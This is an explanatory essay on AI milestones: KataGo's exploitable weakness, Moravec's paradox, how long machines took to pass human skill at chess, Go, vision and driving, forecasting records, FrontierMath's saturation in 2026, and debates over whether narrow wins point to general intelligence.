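KataGo is still as strong on average, and the weakness matters very little to a professional who studies with it. The attack was also found through unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed, which nobody can get against a human player. If someone could play Lee Sedol thousands of times and wipe his memory after each game, they might find odd weaknesses in his play too. But Pelrine needed no such practice once he understood the method, and a person who kept losing in the same way would soon become suspicious.

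### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He argued that animals have evolved their ability to sense and move over perhaps a billion years, so these things feel effortless to us, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because we are still bad at it.

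The Economist's *The Kamprad test* calls Moravec's paradox a "fundamental truth" and says that physical dexterity takes more computation than Go. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that nobody has tested it, and that it may result from which tasks researchers choose. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as deciphering a lost script. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

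This kind of selection can create a strong pattern from nothing. Imagine 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers discuss only five of the 25 tasks that are easy for both and five of the 25 that are hard for both, but all of the others, the correlation becomes

(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) = −0.67

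According to the essay, the evolutionary explanation is also doubtful, because abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities and so may not be a skill machines can easily acquire alone. But although selection could produce the pattern, nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks to find out whether it did.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes two versions of the paradox. The original was roughly that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning. The popular version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. Image recognition contradicts the popular version, since it is easy for people and machines became good at it after 2012. It fits the original better, because the breakthrough needed much more computing power than Moravec had in 1988.

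Recent robots do not fit either version well. Driverless taxis and racing drones rely on perception and movement, and they compete well with people in the right conditions. MonoRace even steers with a tiny network, although it needed a lot of simulated practice.

Household work has been harder, but it has also improved with more varied training. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. After training on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test home. The robots still made mistakes, and the company didn't compare them with people.

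Whether a machine can practise a task many times, in realistic conditions and with reliable feedback, is probably a better guide to its performance than how hard the task feels to people. Chess and drone racing have good simulators, but it is much harder to build one that accurately captures how a wet towel folds.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that people overestimate machines because they confuse performance with competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that it isn't food. A program could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge. Brooks's example has aged, since current general-purpose models can answer questions about frisbees, but people could make the same mistake about the pneumonia program, because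 its performance on scans from familiar hospitals suggested a competence it didn't have.

Animals can mislead researchers in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to tell apart subtly different colours on maze walls. The rats were smelling the paint, and they failed once the researchers controlled for the smell.

Human experts also fail outside their training. The crew of Air France 447, for example, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put back about 16 pieces, while a beginner managed about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. In a 2013 experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had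 added.

Chess masters also fail in strange conditions, so such failures don't prove that a machine has no real competence. It is more useful to ask how far a skill extends and what happens beyond its limits. People still have two advantages over the narrow systems. Their mistakes vary more from one person to another, as with faces, so a colleague may catch them. People can also adapt during the task, as Minchan Kim did when he let an AI drone lead until it hit a gate and couldn't recover. KataGo, by contrast, kept losing in the same way until its developers changed its training.

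## How fast did machines pass through the range of human skill, and who foresaw it?

Machines took 40 to 50 years to get from a beginner's level at chess to better than the world champion, at least 30 years to do the same at Go, and as little as three years in one test of image recognition. Some forecasters expected computers to win decades before they did, while others thought machines would take far longer than they did at Go and research-level mathematics.

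### Measuring the human range

The human range is the span of skill at a task from a beginner to the best person. It is easiest to measure in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), one of a series of case studies by a research group, puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the highest human rating at Carlsen's 2882. By the Elo formula, the beginner's expected score against Carlsen is

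1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 800)/400)) ≈ 1/160,000

or about one point in 160,000 games. Nobody has tested the formula over such a large gap, but the range is clearly very wide.

For most other tasks, somebody has to decide where the range starts and ends.

| Task | First amateur-level system | First win over the best people or a stated baseline | Years between | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
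| Chess | 1957 | 1997 (match with Kasparov) or 2006 (ratings) | 40 or 49 | Start doubtful, end good to within a decade |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2016 (Lee Sedol) or 2017 (Ke Jie) | About 30 or more | Start an informed guess, end firm |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 (one annotator) or about 2020 (five trained labellers) | 3 or about 8 | Very few people at both ends |
| Drone racing | About 2017 | 2022 (Swift against three champions) | About 5 | Start a guess, end true of one track |
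| City driving | 2007 | By 2024 (average drivers in Waymo's cities) | About 17 | Start doubtful, best drivers not tested |

The chess start date comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, who gave a 1957 program a rating of about 800 without citing a source. The 2006 date comes from a Swedish list on which the program Rybka reached 2902, while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Ratings from separate lists aren't comparable, so Rybka's 51-point lead means little. Deep Fritz's win over Kramnik that year is better evidence.

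*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on estimates by people who wrote or followed the early programs, which seldom played in human tournaments. The date when machines passed the best humans is much firmer. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him in more than half. Inferring results against one opponent from results against another can fail, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but the May version had also won all three games of its match with Ke Jie.

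AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its estimate of an untrained person's skill at image classification on five people, who were its researchers and some friends. With no time limit, they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed the median in 2012 but not the best of the five. The 2015 date for the end of the crossing depends on Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%. Shankar and colleagues' trained labellers were still ahead of that year's programs, and using them as the baseline moves the end to about 2020.

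The start date for drone racing is a guess based on a 2017 test, in which a drone from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory averaged 13.9 seconds a lap and an expert pilot averaged 11.1. The drone would probably have beaten most amateurs, but none took part. The start date for driving is 2007, when the finalists in DARPA's race did roughly what a learner can do. Waymo's cars have since passed the average driver, but that is only partway through the human range.

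### Why some crossings took decades

The length of a crossing depends on the width of the range and the speed of progress:

years = width of the human range / yearly improvement

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). At that rate, they would take about 42 years to cover the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen. Go programs gained about one stone a year, so each year they needed one fewer extra stone at the start to play evenly against the same opponent. A stone is worth about one rank, and the highest amateur rank is 36 steps above the lowest beginner's rank, so Go programs would take about 36 years to cover that range.

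In the ImageNet contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, or about five percentage points a year. AI Impacts puts the median error of untrained people at 19%, and Karpathy's was 5.1%, a gap of 14 points. At about five points a year, machines should have crossed that gap in just under three years, which is how long they took.

The short crossing therefore doesn't mean that vision was easy. People have studied chess for centuries, and some devote their lives to it, so the top of the human range is very high. For ImageNet, Karpathy practised on 500 photographs. AI Impacts notes that hardly anyone classifies ImageNet pictures for fun, so we don't know how well a talented person could do after years of training.

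Fields also differed in how much of the work came before machines reached the human range. The first complete chess program was probably already as good as a human beginner, so nearly all the work of computer chess took place within that range. In vision, most of the work came earlier. Researchers had been trying to make computers see since the 1960s, and AI Impacts counts at least 14 years between LeNet, an early success in 1998, and AlexNet. Counted from the first attempts, chess, Go and image classification all took roughly half a century.

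Machines can improve faster at newer tasks because researchers start with better tools. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft. In 2017, drone racers already had cheap cameras, small fast processors and working neural networks.

Money also affects the pace of progress. In 2013, the leading Go programs that Grace listed came from individuals, pairs and university groups. DeepMind then assigned a large team to the problem and used Google's computers.

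### Faster computers or better programs?

Grace compared the contributions of better algorithms and better hardware to progress in six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Her data for chess and Go were noisy but fitted a roughly equal split.

Researchers separate the two by holding one fixed. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra move added about 200 Elo points at ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Since a computer had to be about six times faster to search one move deeper, doubling its speed added about 77 points (200 / log₂(6)). Grace's figures for later programs are lower, mostly between 30 and 60 points.

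A rough calculation over a longer period gives a similar result. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with the best program on the Swedish list in 1984, which was rated 1631 and ran on a 4-megahertz chip. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558, a gain of 1,927 points. If computers doubled in speed every two years, there were 18 doublings. If each doubling added 60 points, faster hardware explains 1,080 points, or 56% of the gain. If each added 30 points, it explains 28%, and in both cases better programs account for the rest.

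*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the most direct test, a set of matches between old and new versions of Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. Doubling a program's thinking time is equivalent to running it on a computer twice as fast. Computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50% to 70%. These percentages are approximate, because the matches were only about 100 games each and the games were fast, but they agree well with Grace's.

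Any such split is a little artificial, because some good ideas only work on fast machines. Fourteen years before AlexNet, LeNet had the same basic design, but the design didn't win contests until researchers had graphics processors and a million labelled photographs. Stockfish's neural network would have been far too slow on a chip from 1984.

### The record of forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the best-known early forecast in a November 1957 lecture, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted: "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it (AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*). They also expected machines to handle the full range of problems that people can think about, though only in a "visible future" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that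 think learn and create arrived*, 2020). A chess player who knew their program recalls laughing at the chess forecast because he knew too much about chess (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*).

In 1968 the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it wouldn't. He played no serious match until 1977 because no program was good enough (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). In August 1978 he beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ (Chesspedia, *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*). He had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, to 1988. He was narrowly right, as the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

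| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be chess champion within 10 years | Took 40 years |
| John McCarthy | 1968 | A program will beat Levy within 10 years | Took 21 years |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | 1997 | It may be 100 years or more before a computer beats people at Go | Took 19 years |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program | 2014 | Maybe ten years until a program beats a top professional without a handicap | Took 2 years |
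| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Took 8 years, in one city |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had only a small driverless service in 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Programs will outperform radiologists within five years | Not established ten years later |

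The forecasts about chess, driving and radiology were too early, and those about Go were too late. People tend to remember forecasts that were badly wrong, so the table can't show how accurate forecasters usually are. The table does count against the idea that AI researchers are always too optimistic, since Coulom, who built Go programs, was too cautious.

Knowing chess didn't make sceptics reliable forecasters either. The chess player who laughed at Simon was right to doubt his ten-year forecast. But Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that in 1984 a panel of experts still couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the top player. In an interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer world champion "nonsense", but that he was now sure there would be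 one.

The panel could have made a better forecast by extending the trend in chess ratings in a straight line. In 1980 the best chess programs had ratings of about 2000. At 50 points a year, they would reach Kasparov's peak of 2851 after 17 years, in 1997. At 40 points a year, another estimate that Grace cites, they would reach it in 2001.

The same method works for Go. In 2013 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion, after starting with four extra stones. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would need no handicap by 2017. Ishida was well past his best, so a cautious forecaster might have added a year or two, but that would still have been more accurate than Coulom's forecast of ten years.

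These calculations have the benefit of hindsight, since nobody could be sure at the time that the trends would continue. Simon and Newell had no trend to extrapolate in 1957. But where a steady measure exists, extrapolating from it seems to have worked better than asking experts how hard the task feels.

The forecasts about driving and radiology failed for a different reason. A program needs only a few good games to win at Go, but a driverless taxi has to be safe on millions of ordinary trips before anyone will let it work alone. Brin's forecast was only three years off if one city is enough, but much further off if "ordinary people" means most people. Brin and Musk also had a commercial interest in sounding confident.

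Hinton also said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training new radiologists, which was clearly wrong. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The increase doesn't show that image-analysis programs are bad, because demand for scans has grown and radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

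### What lists of milestones leave out

A history of tasks that machines have won gives a misleading idea of how long tasks take, because tasks that they haven't won aren't in it. Suppose researchers started on 100 tasks in 1960 and machines had mastered ten of them by 2026, after an average of 30 years. A list of the ten would suggest that a task takes 30 years. But the other 90 have already taken 66 years each, so even if machines mastered all of them tomorrow, the true average would be

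(10 × 30 + 90 × 66) / 100 = 62.4 years

All five tasks in the table of crossings are ones where machines reached some human baseline, so the table has this fault too.

Grace found a clear example of the effect in programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. In regular competitions, the programs improved by 5% to 15% a year. One researcher had separately picked problems to illustrate how fast the field was moving, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speed-up of about 180,000 times. Improving by 15% a year would have made programs less than three times faster over that period. Grace therefore trusts problems chosen in advance more than problems chosen after seeing the results. She also warns that abilities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those people care about, such as how well speech recognition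 works in all the places they want to use it.

Popular charts of AI progress add a further distortion. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) covers tests from handwriting recognition to programming, and puts them all on one scale:

plotted score = 100 × (program's score − human score) / (human score − first program's score)

Every line therefore starts at −100 and reaches zero when a program matches people. If people score 90% on a test, the line starts at −100 whether the first program scored 30% or 80%. Researchers usually write a new test when programs have become good at the old one, so the first program to take it already builds on decades of work, and a steep line can mean only that the test is new.

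Selection can also make machines look worse. People who keep lists of things computers can't do remove each item once a computer does it, so the lists always make machines seem to be failing. Go was a standard item before 2016. Avoiding both mistakes requires choosing the tasks in advance and reporting every result.

The mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI and unsolved mathematical problems, that "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him and responds by testing five AI models on 68 open problems of the kind that the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose. The models had up to $300 of computing for each problem and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the others solved none. Solving even two is remarkable,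 since nobody had solved them before, but news reports of solved problems alone would have suggested a much higher success rate.

### FrontierMath's 14 months

The fastest rise on a hard test came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. For its hardest level, Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a piece of research and turned it into one question with an answer a computer could check. When Epoch released the 50 problems in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The example page once carried a note that some problems might resist AI for decades, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

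GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Epoch corrected the test in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch fixed 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On the new set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 out of 41 problems, because two of the 43 are public and don't normally count. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

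Some of the rise must come from the correction, because a model that gave the right answer to a faulty problem may have received no credit. But the correction can't explain most of it. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three problems across all their attempts. Even if they had also correctly answered all 12 problems that Epoch later fixed, they would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it couldn't, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also did nearly as well as Astra.

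Forecasters missed this too. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at only 4%. They thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely. Their error is partly excusable because they didn't know that Epoch was about to repair the test.

Nobody has measured the range of human skill on FrontierMath, so the models' rise on it can't be described as a crossing of that range, as it can in chess or Go. Epoch says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. No mathematician knows all the branches that Tier 4 covers, so a person working alone would probably score very low. By that standard the models of September 2026 are far beyond any individual, but the comparison measures breadth of knowledge as much as depth.

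### Why a saturated test is not a mastered occupation

Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that models get near-top scores within months on tests that were meant to last for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose by 30 percentage points in a year. The survey also cites a review that judged up to 42% of the questions on some widely used tests to be invalid, so a high score isn't always a sign of high ability.

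Even a perfect score on a sound test measures only the part of a job that can be tested. A mathematician has to find a question worth asking, notice when it's the wrong one, and persuade other people that the answer is right. In Tier 4, the problem writers found the questions during weeks of preparation, and a program checks only the final answer. A referee would have sent back the few solutions at Tier 4's launch because, Sina reports, they relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own, so this weakness may be fading.

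A job also strings many tasks together. If each step succeeds 97.6% of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance of getting through 20 steps is

0.976²⁰ ≈ 62%

People make mistakes at every step too, but they usually notice some and correct them. A machine's ability to do the same matters a great deal in real work, and a test with one answer per question doesn't measure it.

The gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance is easiest to see with robots. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, but at 12% of real household tasks. Robots could reach near-perfect scores on RLBench within a year and still not be much use for housework.

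## Do wins at single tasks show that general machine intelligence could follow?

Wins at chess, driving or recognition are some evidence that general machine intelligence is possible, but on their own they are weak evidence that it is likely or near.

"Possible" means a machine with general intelligence could exist. "Likely" means people will probably build one, say this century. "Near" means within a decade or two. A crewed flight to Neptune is probably possible, but nobody is likely to attempt one soon.

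The case that general machine intelligence is possible doesn't depend much on contests between people and machines. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so anyone who thinks a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does already has a reason to think a machine could be generally intelligent. Someone who thinks brains have an ability no computer can have may conclude from Deep Blue's win only that chess doesn't require that ability.

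### What people infer from lists of wins

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) surveyed successful systems for board games, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, face and speech recognition, and automated trading. He called essentially all of these systems narrow, though he thought some of their components, such as search algorithms and classifiers, might be useful in a general one.

Bostrom based his forecast on surveys of experts, not on the list. The median expert put the chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought the experts gave too little weight to later dates. He concluded only that such a machine had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, which he called a weak conclusion.

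*Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a book review in Scientific American, reported that most experts expected strong machine intelligence this century if trends continued. It added that such predictions are very uncertain because we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence". Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* focuses more on what happens once machines become smarter than people.

Others cite the same wins but don't think they show that general intelligence could follow. An article on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's site, lists Deep Blue, Watson (the IBM program that won at *Jeopardy!*), AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but denies that such programs have anything like common sense or critical thinking. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *AGI Progress Report*, when chatbots were still new, that Watson and AlphaGo had led some people to overestimate the technology behind them. He thought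 general intelligence might take 50 or 100 years to achieve.

These writers mostly agree about what the machines did, but they disagree about what else must be true for a win at chess to be evidence about general machine intelligence. Four arguments are meant to supply the missing premises.

### Moravec's flood

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and memorisation are the lowlands, chess and proving theorems are foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Rising computer performance is like a flood. It had drowned the lowlands fifty years earlier and had now reached the foothills. His argument runs roughly like this:

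1. Computers are universal machines, so the right program on a powerful enough computer could do any of these tasks.
2. Computers have overtaken people at one task after another as they have become more powerful.
3. Computers will keep getting more powerful.
4. Therefore machines will eventually overtake people at all of them. At the rate of the 1990s, Moravec thought, this would take about another half-century.

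The physicist Max Tegmark used the same image of rising water in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He added that the water might one day reach the work of designing AI, after which machines could improve themselves and the flood could rise much faster.

The picture of AI progress as a single rising water level assumes that progress at chess is evidence of progress at conversation. Deep Blue is a counterexample, because doubling its speed would have left it just as bad at conversation. If engineers solve each task with a separate method, each remaining task may take as much work as the earlier ones did, and some may need ideas that nobody has had.

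### Proving the sceptics wrong

Early AI researchers often built programs to answer claims that no machine could ever do a particular task. One such program, the Logic Theorist, proved most of the theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. According to Bostrom, this refuted the idea that machines could "only think numerically".

Sceptics say that general machine intelligence is impossible because no machine could ever do a particular task. When a machine does that task, it shows that their reason was a bad one, but it gives no positive evidence that general machine intelligence could follow. A person can accept that a computer plays chess and still doubt that one will ever run a school.

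A more ambitious version holds that sceptics have been wrong so often that we should discount what they say next. The same reasoning would also discount predictions that general machine intelligence will come soon, because optimists have a bad record too. Bostrom agrees that people who said "never" have repeatedly been wrong, but he writes that AI researchers have more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably on real tasks. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

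In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing suggested that people think machines can't be kind, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream because they wrongly generalise from the machines they have seen, nearly all of which were built for one narrow purpose. People who conclude from a list of famous wins that general machine intelligence could follow are reasoning in the same way.

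### One method for many tasks

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had all tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems. In each case, he wrote, general methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better. He singled out two such methods, search and learning.

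Sutton advised researchers to work on methods that improve with computing power and to stop trying to build their own knowledge into programs. The argument for general intelligence adds that if the same few methods have worked on many unrelated tasks, and computing keeps getting cheaper, those methods will probably work on most of the remaining tasks.

This is the best of the four arguments because it addresses the main weakness of Moravec's picture. Deep Blue's success was little evidence about machine vision, but neural networks trained on data or by trial and error now play Go, recognise faces, transcribe speech and race drones. Stockfish's switch to a learned evaluation illustrates Sutton's lesson.

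The essay simplifies this history, though. In chess, better programs seem to have contributed about as much as faster computers, and some of the improvements in programs came from careful thought about chess. Learning also depended on people, who wrote simulators, chose rewards, labelled a million photographs and mapped cities. A method that works on tasks prepared this way may not work on tasks that nobody knows how to prepare. AlphaZero's success shows that its method is general, but it doesn't show that the machine is, because AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch.

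Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised a different objection in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, which *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020) quotes at length. They feared that the field was stuck at a "local maximum", meaning an approach that is better than anything similar but not good enough to reach the goal. Every step feels like progress to a walker in fog who always goes uphill, but the walker may end up on a lower hill and have to go down before climbing any higher. Marcus and Davis thought this had happened to researchers because large data sets had made narrow successes so easy to get.

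Nobody can rule out from these wins alone that current methods will stall before reaching general intelligence, since methods that eventually stall can also produce a long run of successes. But this concern weakens each time the same methods succeed at a task that critics had cited as an example of what those methods couldn't do.

### Extrapolating to a date

Only the fourth argument gives much reason to think that general machine intelligence is near. In his version of it, Moravec estimates how much computing a brain does and then works out when a cheap computer will match it.

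He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. By his estimate, it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

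Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS, roughly 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, the close match between them supported the estimate.

It's hard to see how this check could have failed. Nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible. Later programs also needed much less computing. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second on a phone. At Moravec's estimate of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS, nearly 10,000 times less than Deep Blue. His method would then imply that a chess player uses about 1/300,000 of a brain.

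Moravec saw chess as a preview of what would happen in other fields when they got comparable computing power. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990, most AI programs ran on computers that performed about 1 million instructions per second, because researchers bought cheaper machines as prices fell. Chess was an exception because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent their best machines. Image recognition later followed this pattern quite well once researchers had graphics processors.

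In a peer commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant that progress depends on the computer a typical researcher has. If so, he pointed out, we could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. As his question shows, the extrapolation leaves out the people who have to work out what to do with the computers.

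Moravec's hardware forecast was good. High-end graphics processors for home computers now do around 100 trillion simple operations per second, which is 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. He also foresaw that developers would train programs on large computers and then copy them onto many smaller ones. But a processor of that speed doesn't by itself give a machine human abilities, so his estimate is at best a minimum requirement.

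Extrapolation worked for chess because Elo ratings measured what people wanted to forecast. General intelligence has no equivalent rating, so Moravec had to extrapolate computing power instead. Forecasts based on even a good measure can be wrong when methods change. In 2014 Bostrom extrapolated the recent progress of Go programs and, like Coulom, got a date about eight years after AlphaGo's win.

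### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that early success means one is on the way to the goal. He had seen it in machine translation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes his report that in the first year, researchers solved so many problems that they thought a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years.

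In a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty across AI. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines could play poor chess on a full-sized board. The chess program written by Newell, Simon and a colleague lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

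In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) described the first-step fallacy as the belief that we have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Bostrom gives a calculation that shows how a method can succeed and still lead nowhere. Suppose a program proves theorems by trying every possible sequence of steps, with five choices for each line. For a proof of five lines, it has to check

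5⁵ = 3,125 sequences

which is easy. For a proof of 50 lines, it has to check

5⁵⁰ ≈ 8.9 × 10³⁴

Trying every possible 50-line sequence, at a billion sequences per second, would take nearly three billion billion years. A program that finds five-line proofs by trying every sequence isn't a tenth of the way to finding 50-line proofs, because nobody could ever find those by the same method.

It is a fallacy to assume that an early success guarantees reaching the final goal, but some early successes are real progress toward it. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered only 120 feet, yet it was a step toward long-distance flight. To judge whether a win at a single task is similar progress toward general machine intelligence, we need to know whether the method still works as problems get harder, and that takes more than one success.

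Critics such as Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were often right that a particular method was failing, but wrong to expect that the task would stay out of reach. Machines later learned to translate well enough for many uses, but with statistical methods that owed little to the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert (1968) attacked Dreyfus's arguments one after another in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

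### Mitchell on the missing continuum

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which is a stronger claim than the charge of a first-step fallacy requires. Journalists and companies had described Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, and she thinks they misunderstood what intelligence is.

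Mitchell's main reason for doubting that wins at single tasks lead to general intelligence is that narrow systems can succeed without common sense. She means the basic knowledge of space, time, cause and other people that infants begin to show, and the ability to use it in new situations. People bring this to every task. If she is right, a thousand narrow systems put together would still lack it. She also thinks human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, a body and a sense of self, so it may be impossible to separate out and build a purely rational general intelligence.

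She also blames the names researchers choose. If they call a test "reading comprehension", people will report that a machine that passes it can read, even when it has only learned statistical shortcuts. Computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this habit in 1976. He suggested that a programmer tempted to call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" instead, and see if anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

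Mitchell is persuasive about single-purpose systems. KataGo's losses to amateurs and the pneumonia program that recognised hospitals are what she would predict. But there is at least one continuum, because human intelligence evolved from that of other animals. Bostrom attributes our large gain in ability to relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation. This suggests that general intelligence needn't be wholly separate from the abilities that came before it, though it doesn't show that Deep Blue is on the same path.

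Some of her examples have also held up better than others. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines. She left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough for general machine intelligence, and she did not claim that it is impossible.

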